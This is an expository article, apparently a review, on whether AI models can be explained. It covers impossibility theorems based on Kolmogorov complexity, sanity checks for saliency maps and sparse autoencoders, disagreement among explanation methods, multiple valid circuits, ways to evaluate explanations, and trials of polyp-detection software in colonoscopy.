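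SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, perhaps because networks trained on simple tables are nearly linear around each case. On the images, no method clearly beat guessing. However, these experiments tested one pixel at a time, which is a poor test of a heat map because people usually look at whole regions. The results for tables are more worrying, since a refused borrower might ask whether a higher income would help.

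Gradients avoid the problem in the table, because they are +1 and −2 for the first two models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients are always reliable for small enough changes, but they can mislead about larger ones. The more general remedy is to run the model on the changed input. At 1.1, the first two models give 1.1 and 0.8, so the increase raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

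Testing a model directly takes many more runs when several features might matter together. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten pixels that make up a watermark on an X-ray, and a model whose output can't change faster than a known rate. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect more than 90% of the models that are sensitive to the watermark, without any false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Running a small classifier 20,000 times is easy, but doing the same with a model like Kimi K3 for every question would take a lot of computation.

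They also cite a related result by Hidde Fokkema, Rianne de Heide and Tim van Erven on using attributions as advice. Suppose a program rejects every score between 4 and 6 and accepts all others. Someone at 4.9 should lower their score, and someone at 5.1 should raise it. If the sign of an attribution gives the direction, and the attribution changes smoothly with the score, it must be zero somewhere between 4.9 and 5.1, where it gives no advice. A counterfactual explanation can avoid this by switching abruptly from one answer to the other, or by offering both.

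### Why a much shorter description must be wrong somewhere

These theorems cover only weighted sums and attributions, and might not apply to a cleverer kind of explanation. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) used Kolmogorov complexity to look for a limit on every kind of explanation. The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces it. A text that repeats "01" a million times has a low complexity because a one-line program can print it. The results of two million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about two million bits, because they have no pattern that would allow a shorter program. The choice of programming language changes the figure by at most a fixed amount.

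Let K(f) be the complexity of a model and K(g) that of an explanation that predicts the model's outputs. Rao's main theorem is that

if K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x

where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language. Suppose the explanation matched the model on every input. The program for the explanation would then also be a program for the model, so the model's shortest program could be no longer than the explanation's, which contradicts the assumption.

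This result follows almost directly from the definition of Kolmogorov complexity. It guarantees only one mistake, which might be on an input that nobody will ever use. The limit depends on the length of the model's shortest possible description, not on the model's size. A network with billions of weights that had learned to add two numbers perfectly would have an exact explanation one line long. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so nobody knows how short the description of a real network could be. Even a short program may be hard to understand.

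Rao also makes stronger claims, and not all of them hold as stated. For a model that gives random yes-or-no answers, Rao claims that any explanation even slightly shorter than the full list of answers will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. But an explanation that lists three-quarters of the answers and gives "yes" for the rest would be about a quarter shorter than the full list and wrong on only about an eighth of the inputs.

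Rao proves that an explanation of a given complexity can be at least as accurate near a single case as over all inputs, because the global explanation can be reused locally. Often a much simpler explanation is enough near that case. But Rao's argument that local explanations stay short works only in neighbourhoods so small that the output barely changes, where the explanation can just state the output. "Your risk is about 0.90, and would be about 0.90 for anyone almost identical to you" is short and accurate, but it doesn't tell the patient why their risk is that high.

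Rao concludes that no system of regulation can allow unrestricted AI capabilities and also require explanations that are understandable to people and have negligible error. This is a sensible warning to legislators, but few laws require that much. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, for example, the Court of Justice didn't require a description from which CK could predict the firm's score for everyone in Austria.

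### Four things that can't all be true

Whether developers can respond to Rao's result by building simpler models, as Rudin recommends, depends on how difficult the task is, which Rao's main theorem leaves out. Suzuki and Wang (2026) include task difficulty in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*. They prove that four conditions can't all hold: the AI works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is short, and the explanation is completely faithful. They treat shortness as a minimum requirement for understanding, so they don't have to define understanding itself.

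Their measure of performance is perplexity. If x is the question, y is the right answer and Q(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to that answer, the perplexity is 1/Q(y|x). A model that gives the right answer a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. The theorem uses the logarithm, which is 3 bits in this case and can be thought of as the model's surprise at the right answer. An explanation e is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate, as precisely as anyone likes, the probability that the model gives to every possible output. Finally, C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces the answer when given the question. For every model, question and answer,

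−log Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

where |e| is the number of characters in the explanation, L is the largest number of bits needed for one character, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model. In words, the model's surprise plus the length of the explanation must be at least about as large as the complexity of the right answer. The same holds on average over all the questions and answers in an environment.

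The proof treats an explanation as a way to compress data. In the proof, a sender wants to give the right answer to a colleague who already has the question. The sender first sends the explanation, from which the colleague can calculate the model's probabilities for all possible answers. The sender then sends a short code that identifies the right answer. Standard coding methods need only about 3 bits for an answer with a probability of 1/8, and about 10 bits for one with a probability of 1/1,024. The explanation and the code are enough to produce the answer, so their combined length can't be much less than that of the shortest program that does so. The extra logarithm accounts for the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

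Two invented models show when this matters. The first predicts 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. The results are complex, but even the best model can only give each side a probability of one half, so its surprise is 1,000 bits. Its complete explanation is one short sentence. The second model has memorized the seven-digit phone numbers of 100,000 people, and the numbers follow no pattern. It gives the right number with near certainty, so its surprise is low. If we treat all 100,000 names as one question, the right answer has a complexity of about 2.3 million bits. Any completely faithful explanation of the model must therefore be about as long as the phone book.

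A complex environment makes explanations long only if a good model must contain a lot of information about it. Suzuki and Wang prove that the exact probabilities in an environment can be extremely complex even when a model with a very short description performs almost perfectly. For example, the true probabilities might match a simple formula except for tiny differences at two very complicated answers. Describing those differences would take a long program, but ignoring them would barely affect a model's performance.

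For single answers, the theorem is much weaker than the paper's summary suggests. A program can always print the answer, so C(y|x) can't be much greater than the answer's length. Suppose an answer has a complexity of 1,000 bits and the model's surprise is 100 bits. Leaving aside the constant, the explanation then needs about 126 characters at seven bits each, or roughly two lines of text. A decision to approve or refuse a loan is a single bit, so the theorem sets no useful limit on its explanation.

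The definition of faithfulness also concerns only what the model does. By this definition, "The model refuses this application with certainty" is a completely faithful explanation of one decision, although the applicant would learn nothing from it. Suzuki and Wang point out that one can include the model's internal activity by treating it as part of the output. The theorem then also applies to accounts of a model's mechanisms, such as those that mechanistic interpretability tries to produce.

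Nobody can calculate how complex a real environment is, so Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that tasks such as writing text are too complex for a short program. They point out that programs wrote poorly until language models became large. The hypothesis is plausible, since a model that can answer questions about history, chemistry and law must store a huge number of facts that don't follow from one another. A model's weights are a completely faithful description of it, but Suzuki and Wang estimate that even a small language model's weights would take years to read.

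Suzuki and Wang conclude from this that regulators should assume explanations of AI will always be incomplete. That goes too far, because a court that uses Rudin's short list of rules to predict arrests has a complete and faithful explanation. They accept that this is possible where a simple model performs well enough, which may often be the case for courts and banks.

### Claims without a proof

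*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists "unexplainability", the claim by some writers that advanced AI can't be explained even in principle, as not proven. The argument for it relies on treating an explanation as a kind of proof, and on theorems about what formal systems can't prove or define. Most explanations that doctors or borrowers need aren't proofs in this sense. The paper lists one result on "incomprehensibility" as proven, but that result defines comprehension as the ability to produce a proof.

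Brcic and Yampolskiy also list Rice's theorem, which has been proved. It implies that no program can correctly tell, for every other program, whether its behaviour has a given property, such as ever printing a particular word. The theorem is less of an obstacle for a neural network that takes inputs of a fixed size and always stops after the same number of steps, because a program could in principle check every input, though in practice there would be far too many.

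Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, offers a proof by contradiction. If a set of readable rules completely described a language model, those rules would amount to an expert system, the kind of program engineers built in the 1980s by writing experts' knowledge as if-then rules. But expert systems are much weaker than language models, so no such rules exist. Cheng concludes that the abilities that make language models valuable are exactly the ones that rules can't capture.

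The weak step is the one about expert systems. Engineers couldn't write good enough rules by hand, but such rules might still exist, and someone might be able to extract them from a trained network. If the claim is only that the rules would be too long to read, it resembles the theorems of Rao and of Suzuki and Wang. Even then, the conclusion about valuable abilities doesn't follow, because arithmetic is valuable and children learn explicit rules for it.

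Cheng also argues that a language model couldn't explain itself, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a complex formal system from fully describing itself. But the theorem concerns which statements a system can prove. Programs can describe themselves fully, and some print their own complete code. Cheng does accept that partial explanations are useful, especially for finding dangerous blind spots.

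### What this means for a universal method

None of the theorems rules out meeting any single one of the four demands. The unreadable printout of every weight and calculation, for example, works for any neural network and is completely faithful. No theorem concerns whether regulators and professions will accept a method as the standard, and SHAP remains popular despite what Bilodeau and colleagues proved about it.

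Whether a method can serve every audience is harder to assess, because nobody has formalized the question as a theorem. Han and colleagues show that a single weighted sum generally can't be accurate both for a doctor asking about one patient and for an official asking about thousands. The same program could still produce a different explanation for each of them.

But a universal method would have to be completely faithful for every model, including the one that stores the phone book, and also serve people who can read only a page or two. No explanation of the whole phone-book model can do both, whatever form it takes.

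### Is a partial explanation good enough?

But hardly anyone needs a complete explanation. Most people would be satisfied with "It looks up the name in a stored list and reads out the number", which leaves out all 100,000 phone numbers. Suzuki and Wang themselves recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use.

An incomplete explanation can still be accurate. If a bank tells an applicant that it would have approved the loan with debts below €25,000, that can be true even though it leaves out nearly everything about the model. A short statement can even be true for all inputs. Suppose a network with billions of weights recommends doses of a drug, and a final step reduces any dose above 50 milligrams to 50. Then "it never recommends more than 50 milligrams" is true for every patient. Rao's theorem doesn't apply here because it covers only explanations that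 predict the model's actual output, and this statement isn't enough to work out a patient's dose.

The reply is less convincing when nobody knows in advance which part of the behaviour matters. For example, a lending model might approve any application with a particular misspelled street name. A short description of how the model weighs income and debt could be right about 99.99% of applications and still leave this out. An inspector might know from Rao's theorem that the description must be wrong somewhere, but not where. To find the fault, the inspector would need to test unusual inputs or examine the model's internals.

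Partial explanations can also mislead people who use them to answer a different question. In the example with one feature, an attribution of 1 correctly gives the change in output from the baseline, and misleads only readers who take it as a reason to increase the feature.

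## Can anyone check whether an explanation is true?

A partial explanation is useful only if it is true, but most real models have no independent record of the right explanation to check it against. A bank can find out how well its model predicts repayment by waiting to see who repays. But if one method identifies debt as the main reason for a refusal and another identifies income, the bank has no similar way to check which is right. This is a major reason no method has become the accepted standard.

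Counterfactual explanations are easy to check by rerunning the model with the changed input. Broader claims, such as which inputs mattered most or which parts of a network produced an answer, are harder to check. *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Speith and Langer, 2023) notes that researchers had proposed many ways to evaluate explanations but had not established a gold standard. It also points out that some evaluations measure whether the information is accurate, others whether people understand it, and others whether it achieves a goal such as trust. An explanation can increase trust just by making an output look justified, so users' trust is poor evidence that the explanation is true.

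### Heat maps of a network that has learned nothing

Researchers used to judge heat maps largely by how convincing they looked. If the network recognized a bird and the map highlighted the bird, the map seemed right. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a way to test these maps without knowing the right explanation, which was to destroy what a network had learned and check whether its maps changed.

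In "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps", researchers replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network trained to recognize objects in photographs, with random numbers in 17 stages, from the last layers back to the first. They did the same to smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and items of clothing. The saliency maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes gradients back through a network, produced almost the same maps throughout. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by one from guided backpropagation.

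In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that a picture of a 0 might carry the label 7, and trained networks until they had memorized more than 95% of these labels. Such a network labels new pictures no better than chance. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, so someone looking at the map could easily have believed that the network recognized it.

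With Integrated Gradients, the outline of the bird remained visible after many of the 17 stages, but the pattern of positive and negative values stopped resembling the original almost immediately. With a black baseline, the method multiplies gradients by the picture's pixel values, so the picture becomes part of the map. If a model is just a weighted sum of pixels with random weights, plain gradients produce white noise and Integrated Gradients produces a noisy copy of the picture. Adebayo and colleagues got similar-looking maps from an edge detector, an image-processing tool that doesn't use a model.

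Failing this test is more informative than passing it. A map that stays the same when the weights change can't help anyone find a fault in them. Passing shows only that the map depends on the weights, and even a method that turned them into a meaningless pattern would pass.

Later work confirmed some of these results and corrected others. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the pictures. It used pictures with more than one object, such as a shape and a digit, and trained networks to classify one object and ignore the other. On these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label and passed the test, as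 did plain gradients. Guided backpropagation's original failure may therefore have been partly due to pictures with a single prominent object, which almost any map would highlight.

Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new kind of image classifier and found that random weights changed the maps a great deal. The paper took this as a sign that the maps show what the model uses to classify an image, but passing the test can't establish that.

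### When methods disagree

Another problem is that different methods often disagree about the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features came top, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome, but didn't expect the numbers to match. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

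Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest is

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

so two methods that share three of their top five features score 0.6. Stricter measures also require the features to have the same rank or sign. The researchers applied six methods to models of tables, news articles and photographs. On news text, most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked regions of the picture very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. But the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, was only 0.001 across individual pixels.

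Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. In the toy lending example, plain gradients rank debt first and Integrated Gradients ranks income first, and both rankings are correct. Results on data about criminal defendants fit this explanation. Plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. Random sampling is unlikely to be the main cause, because Krishna and colleagues used enough samples for the explanations to stabilize.

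Users still have to decide which explanation to rely on. In a second study, 25 people compared explanations of a network that predicted whether COMPAS would rate a defendant as high risk. When explanations disagreed, participants chose Kernel SHAP in about 67% of the cases that involved it, and the method that multiplies the gradient by the input in 7%. The most common reasons were that a method had better theory behind it or was more recent (33%), that its explanation matched the participant's intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Intuition is particularly unreliable for finding faults, because a surprising explanation may be the one that reveals them.

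The paper's best-known figure is that 86% of practitioners used arbitrary rules to settle disagreements or didn't know how to settle them. That figure represents 12 of 14 people, a sample too small for a precise percentage. Still, it would be surprising if most practitioners had a good rule that none of these 12 had heard of.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This doesn't help with a model already in use, and agreement doesn't guarantee that an explanation is true. SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree exactly about the patient with two signs, but both have the weakness that Bilodeau and colleagues proved.

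### Readable features in random networks

Methods that look inside a network have the same problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applies randomization to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as a longer list of features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Another language model then described each feature and used the description to judge which tokens would activate it.

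In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In a control experiment, every token received new random numbers each time it appeared, and the scores fell to roughly the level of guessing. This suggests that the readable features came from the list of numbers each token starts with, which is normally the same every time, even in a random network. An autoencoder can therefore find a "Texas" feature in a network that has learned nothing about Texas. Heap and colleagues suspect that random layers preserve patterns already present in language, and may even strengthen them.

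Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the usual scores missed. Features in the random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, while those in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The gap in scores between trained and random networks was also larger in small models. They therefore claim only that a high average score is not enough to show that autoencoders have learned something from training.

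*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, so that the features they found could be checked against the real ones. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, four designs of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of them found only 7 to 9% of the features, and the best found 43%. The features they found were mostly the common ones, which is a problem for anyone looking for rare, dangerous behaviour.

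They also tested autoencoders for real language models with some parts held at or near random values. These scored about as well as normal autoencoders: 0.87 against 0.90 for how well descriptions predicted the features, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing one fact without disturbing others.

"Random" is slightly misleading, because many of the closest matches came from a version whose features could turn up to 37 degrees from their random starting directions, which leaves plenty of room to learn. When the directions were completely fixed, the score for editing facts fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6, so that test does detect some learning. Detecting concepts is a weaker test, because fixed directions sometimes did just as well. With more than 70,000 features, one may match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present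 their results as a criticism of the tests, not of autoencoders.

### Eighty-five circuits for one task

A circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour perfectly may not be the only one that does. To look for others, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

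Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time with the rest of the network removed. Each could be read as a series of logical steps in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. For example, the same circuit might be read as checking for "at least one, but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first", which gives the same final answers through different steps. The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with only two possible algorithms and looking for them in the network. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

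As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the first approach rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer explanations, probably because they had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different, but they argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should show why. However, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) offers a proof that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour in a language model.

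Circuits that look different may still work in the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models copying a sequence of tokens. The circuits differed depending on whether the tokens were common or rare, but the connections found for one group of tokens generally worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most groups shared gave at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to follow two different rules, and the tests distinguished the two.

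*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports an exception to this reassuring result: its circuits for the same behaviour were not interchangeable. The paper focuses particularly on explanations filed as evidence. If several defensible analyses give different circuits, a company could file the one that suits it best.

In Cammarata's essay on neurons, removing 18 neurons from a language model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined this kind of demonstration using similar questions on three smaller models, selecting 12 neurons for each question and testing all 4,096 subsets of them. Replacing the activations of all 12 with those from a simpler question, whose answer was "Simba", changed the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing the activations of randomly chosen neurons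 never changed it.

The models rarely needed all 12 changes. In 17 of the 28 cases, two groups with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. This happened in 13 of 15 cases when the model was less sure of its original answer, but in 4 of 13 when it was more confident. Yavuz chose the cutoff between less and more confident after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs a new test. Even so, an experiment that identifies one important group of neurons doesn't rule out another.

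### Does it matter if several explanations fit?

Several circuits may fit a network's behaviour because the network contains a backup. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simple example in which components A and B both copy the input, and the output is on if either component is on. Either component alone reproduces the behaviour, and preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help because the two are the same size. But if the network relied only on A, switching A off would stop the output, and it doesn't. Only an explanation that includes both components predicts this, so switching them off one at a time shows which explanation is correct.

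Some philosophers would also reject the demand for a single explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that biologists describe mechanisms at several levels without treating any one as the true one, and argues that there is no reason to assume a neural network has one correct division into parts. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that researchers can meaningfully compare two interpretations only at a fixed level of detail, and that this means accepting several valid interpretations. Both points are reasonable, but they don't fully answer Méloux and colleagues, who kept the level of detail and the purpose fixed and still found thousands of incompatible explanations.

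Méloux and colleagues suggest, more practically, that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts what the model will do and helps people control it. Physicists similarly use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. How much it matters whether an explanation is unique depends on the question. A court has no reason to care if two circuits for a lending model differ only in which neurons carry the debt figure, but it needs to know which circuit is right if only one uses the applicant's address.

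### Many explanations instead of one

Another response is to collect many explanations. In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026), Li generated 10,000 artificial credit scores from a known formula:

score = 850 + 2.5 × history − 15 × inquiries − 4 × delinquencies − 100 × utilization

Li then trained five kinds of model, which all predicted the scores with low error, and compared the average sizes of their SHAP values with the correct values for the formula.

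| Feature | True formula | Random forest | Support vector machine | Basic neural network | Convolutional network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 31.25 | 29.6 | 27.7 | 30.5 | 35.4 | 31.4 |
| Inquiries | 37.5 | 35.8 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 37.8 | 41.8 |
| Delinquencies | 24 | 22.4 | 22.9 | 23.4 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
| Utilization | 25 | 24 | 22.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 | 23.7 |

The values for the true formula are easy to check. History varies evenly between 0 and 50, so its average distance from the mean is 12.5, and 12.5 × 2.5 is 31.25. In all five models, inquiries matter most and history comes second, but two of the models reverse the order of delinquencies and utilization.

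SHAP may still have described each model correctly. Li calls an explanation faithful if it matches the true relationships in the data, whereas so far the word has meant that an explanation matches the model. If the convolutional network gives history more weight than the formula does, a higher SHAP value for history is correct. The table shows why an explanation of one accurate model shouldn't be used as an explanation of the world.

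Li proposes a system in which one language-model agent writes an explanation of the data, another uses it to make predictions, and a third revises the instructions when the predictions are poor. Each explanation therefore has to be useful for prediction, which most explanation methods don't require. The system hides a random 20% of the features in each round to encourage variety, and combines the results of several runs. In a trial with the artificial scores, GPT-4o's typical error was 5.97 without an explanation, 3.36 with a slightly inaccurate one and 0.81 with the true formula.

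An explanation that predicts well may be false. Li has to assume that a badly wrong explanation can't lead to nearly perfect predictions, but Rudin's example of COMPAS shows how that assumption could fail. When race is correlated with age and criminal history, an explanation that wrongly attributes the result to race may still predict well. Li's system also explains patterns in data, so it wouldn't show a refused applicant what the bank's existing model did.

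### Five ways to check

Suppose an explanation of a bank's model gives debt as the main reason for a refusal. One way to check this is to delete the debt figure and see whether the output changes more than when other facts are deleted. This takes little computation and needs only the model's inputs and outputs. But something has to replace the missing figure, and Han and colleagues found, when they compared zeros with random noise, that which explanation method looks best can depend on the replacement. The output may also change because the altered input is unusual. Remove and Retrain avoids this problem by training the model again without the deleted features. However, the result is evidence about a new model, and Krishna and colleagues point out that people who need explanations often have no access to the original.

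Researchers can test an explanation method by planting a flaw in a model, so they know what the explanations should show. The bank could train a copy of its model to refuse everyone from one district and see whether the explanations reveal it, much as Ribeiro and colleagues did with huskies and snow. A method that misses an obvious planted flaw is unlikely to be reliable, but even a method that finds it may still miss a natural fault that is subtler or spread across many features.

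An explanation should also help people predict what the model will do in new cases. This is a demanding test when the cases are unusual. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, for example, correctly predicted that very long lists would confuse their sparse model. Ordinary cases are a much weaker test, because a wrong explanation can still predict them correctly. The descriptions of features in random networks also passed a version of this test.

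Intervening inside a model can show that a component affects the output, but the result depends on the intervention. In one experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero while a model answered questions about capital cities. The model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%, while zeroing random neurons made almost no difference. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals had almost no effect. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so setting them to zero had removed something the model needed for all of them. The 27% drop was therefore not good evidence that the neurons held information about a particular answer, such as Paris.

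Scoring can be just as misleading. Makou and colleagues found that a common, lenient test of circuits leaves in many connections from outside the circuit, which can raise the circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. *Explanation Multiplicity* cites Miller and colleagues, who concluded that faithfulness scores partly reflect the researchers' choices of method.

Finally, researchers can test whether an explanation helps with a task more than a simple alternative does. The bank might check whether explanations help its staff find wrongful refusals better than reviewing the applicants who came closest to approval. This measures usefulness, but a true explanation could still do worse than a good shortcut, as autoencoders often did in Google DeepMind's tests. Comparisons with random networks or deliberately weakened autoencoders are more relevant to truth, since they show how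 high a score is possible with little or no learning.

These checks fail for different reasons, so a claim about debt that passed several would be much more credible than one that passed only the easiest. Nobody has yet combined them into a test that the whole field accepts, and no benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to be accepted that widely. SAEBench is a prominent collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, but Korznikov and colleagues used some of those tests in showing how well handicapped autoencoders can do. The MIB benchmark compares methods for finding circuits. A hospital could not use either benchmark to decide whether to trust a heat map or a counterfactual.

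Speith and Langer think there may never be a single gold standard for evaluating explanations, because the best evaluation depends on the context and may combine several tests. Standards for particular uses seem more achievable. A banking regulator could plant flaws in copies of a lender's model and approve only the explanation methods that reveal them, without first deciding how to test explanations of a model that reads brain scans.

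## Do explanations help doctors and patients?

An explanation can be true and still not help the doctor who reads it. To be useful in a hospital, it should lead to better decisions about patients, or at least stop doctors from relying on an AI tool when the tool is wrong. Medical writers disagreed about whether explanations would do this, and researchers have since tested some of their predictions in experiments.

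### Three steps towards trust

Poon and Sung blamed distrust for the slow adoption of medical AI and proposed opening the black box in steps. Doctors would get some biological explanation of what an algorithm responds to and gain clinical experience with it. Developers would have to show clearly that using it improves patients' outcomes.

Polyp detection is a good test of this proposal. During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera into the bowel to look for growths called polyps, and removes those that might become cancer, most of which are adenomas. Detection software marks anything in the video that looks like a polyp, usually with a box. A biological explanation would also describe which features of the tissue look suspicious. *Explainable AI in Digestive Healthcare and Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (Mascarenhas, Mendes and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of a message saying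 that a region's texture and colour resemble early adenomas in the training data.

Sung later helped survey 165 gastroenterologists and surgeons in the Asia-Pacific region about their trust in such tools (Goh, Chia and colleagues, 2024, *Risk Perception, Acceptance, and Trust of Using AI in Gastroenterology Practice*). About 85% trusted AI to find polyps, and the same share trusted it to tell adenomas from harmless polyps, while 72% trusted it to guide a polyp's removal. The survey didn't explain how any of the algorithms worked.

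These figures probably overstate trust. Medical associations circulated an open invitation, which doctors interested in AI were more likely to accept, and two-thirds of those who replied had already used AI at work. In the detection scenario, they also learned that the algorithm had turned out to be right. "Trust" meant being ready to try the method, which takes much less confidence than relying on it. Even so, the survey is hard to reconcile with the idea that most specialists won't use a polyp detector until someone explains it.

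Adoption in general has also grown since 2021. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* cites a survey in which about 66% of US physicians used some form of machine learning in late 2024. Some of this use may have been clerical. The 41 health professionals surveyed by Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez in *Towards HCXAI* trusted AI more with administrative tasks than with clinical decisions.

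Poon and Sung also expected patients to tolerate few errors from machines. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 62% of about 12,650 patients felt positive about hospitals that use AI to assist diagnosis. The share was 80% among self-described AI experts and 46% among those who said they knew nothing about AI. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which patients were more open to AI making decisions about their care than their providers assumed, provided that a human oversaw it. Neither result shows how patients would react after a machine had harmed someone, which was Poon and Sung's concern.

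### What the polyp trials found

The third step, proof of benefit, is most advanced in colonoscopy. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, review the evidence, including a meta-analysis of 28 randomized trials with 23,861 participants. Detection software raised the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, by about 20% in relative terms. It did not significantly improve detection of sessile serrated lesions, another type of growth, and doctors using it removed more harmless tissue.

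The individual trials differ a great deal:

| Trial | What it measured | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLO-DETECT, 12 English hospitals | Colonoscopies that found an adenoma | 48.4% | 56.6% |
| Six centres, 3,059 people without symptoms | Colonoscopies that found an adenoma | 32.4% | 39.9% |
| Spanish cancer screening programme | Colonoscopies that found advanced growths | 34.6% | 34.8% |
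| TIMELY, people with Lynch syndrome | Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| GAIN | Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.60 | 0.74 |

The first two results are impressive, and in the six-centre trial both expert and less expert doctors improved. But the Spanish trial suggests that many of the extra growths detected are small and matter less. Lynch syndrome is an inherited condition that greatly raises the risk of bowel cancer, so doctors already examine these patients very carefully, which may be why the software added nothing. There is still little evidence that these systems prevent deaths or cancers that appear between screenings. Poon and Sung asked for better clinical outcomes, and a higher detection rate is only a step towards them.

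Explanation seems to have played almost no part in these gains. The trials compared doctors who had the software with doctors who didn't, but did not compare software that explained its alerts with software that only gave them. Mascarenhas and colleagues reasonably count a box around a polyp as an aid to explanation because it lets the doctor verify the find, but the box shows only where to look, not why the network flagged that spot.

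Doctors may not need to know why polyp-detection software marked a piece of tissue, because they can look at the tissue themselves, and a pathologist can examine whatever they remove. They can't check a model's prediction of a patient's risk of cancer in five years this way. Explaining alerts also doesn't help with the polyps that the software misses, since it gives no alert for them.

An explanation would be more useful for deciding what kind of polyp the doctor has found. In one trial of software for this task, experienced doctors were right 75.2% of the time and the software 71.6%. When the two agreed, they were right 78.1% of the time, so agreement is mildly reassuring even without an explanation. When they disagree, the doctor has to decide whose judgment to follow, and a good reason might settle it. Baydili and colleagues found that researchers in gastroenterology often supply heat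 maps or feature attributions but rarely test whether these make sense to clinicians or help them judge better when to trust the tool. The problem extends to other specialties. *A Survey of the Application of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Informatics* (Eshkiki, Tanhaei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers and found that only 44% proposed any validation centred on human users.

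### The case for validation instead

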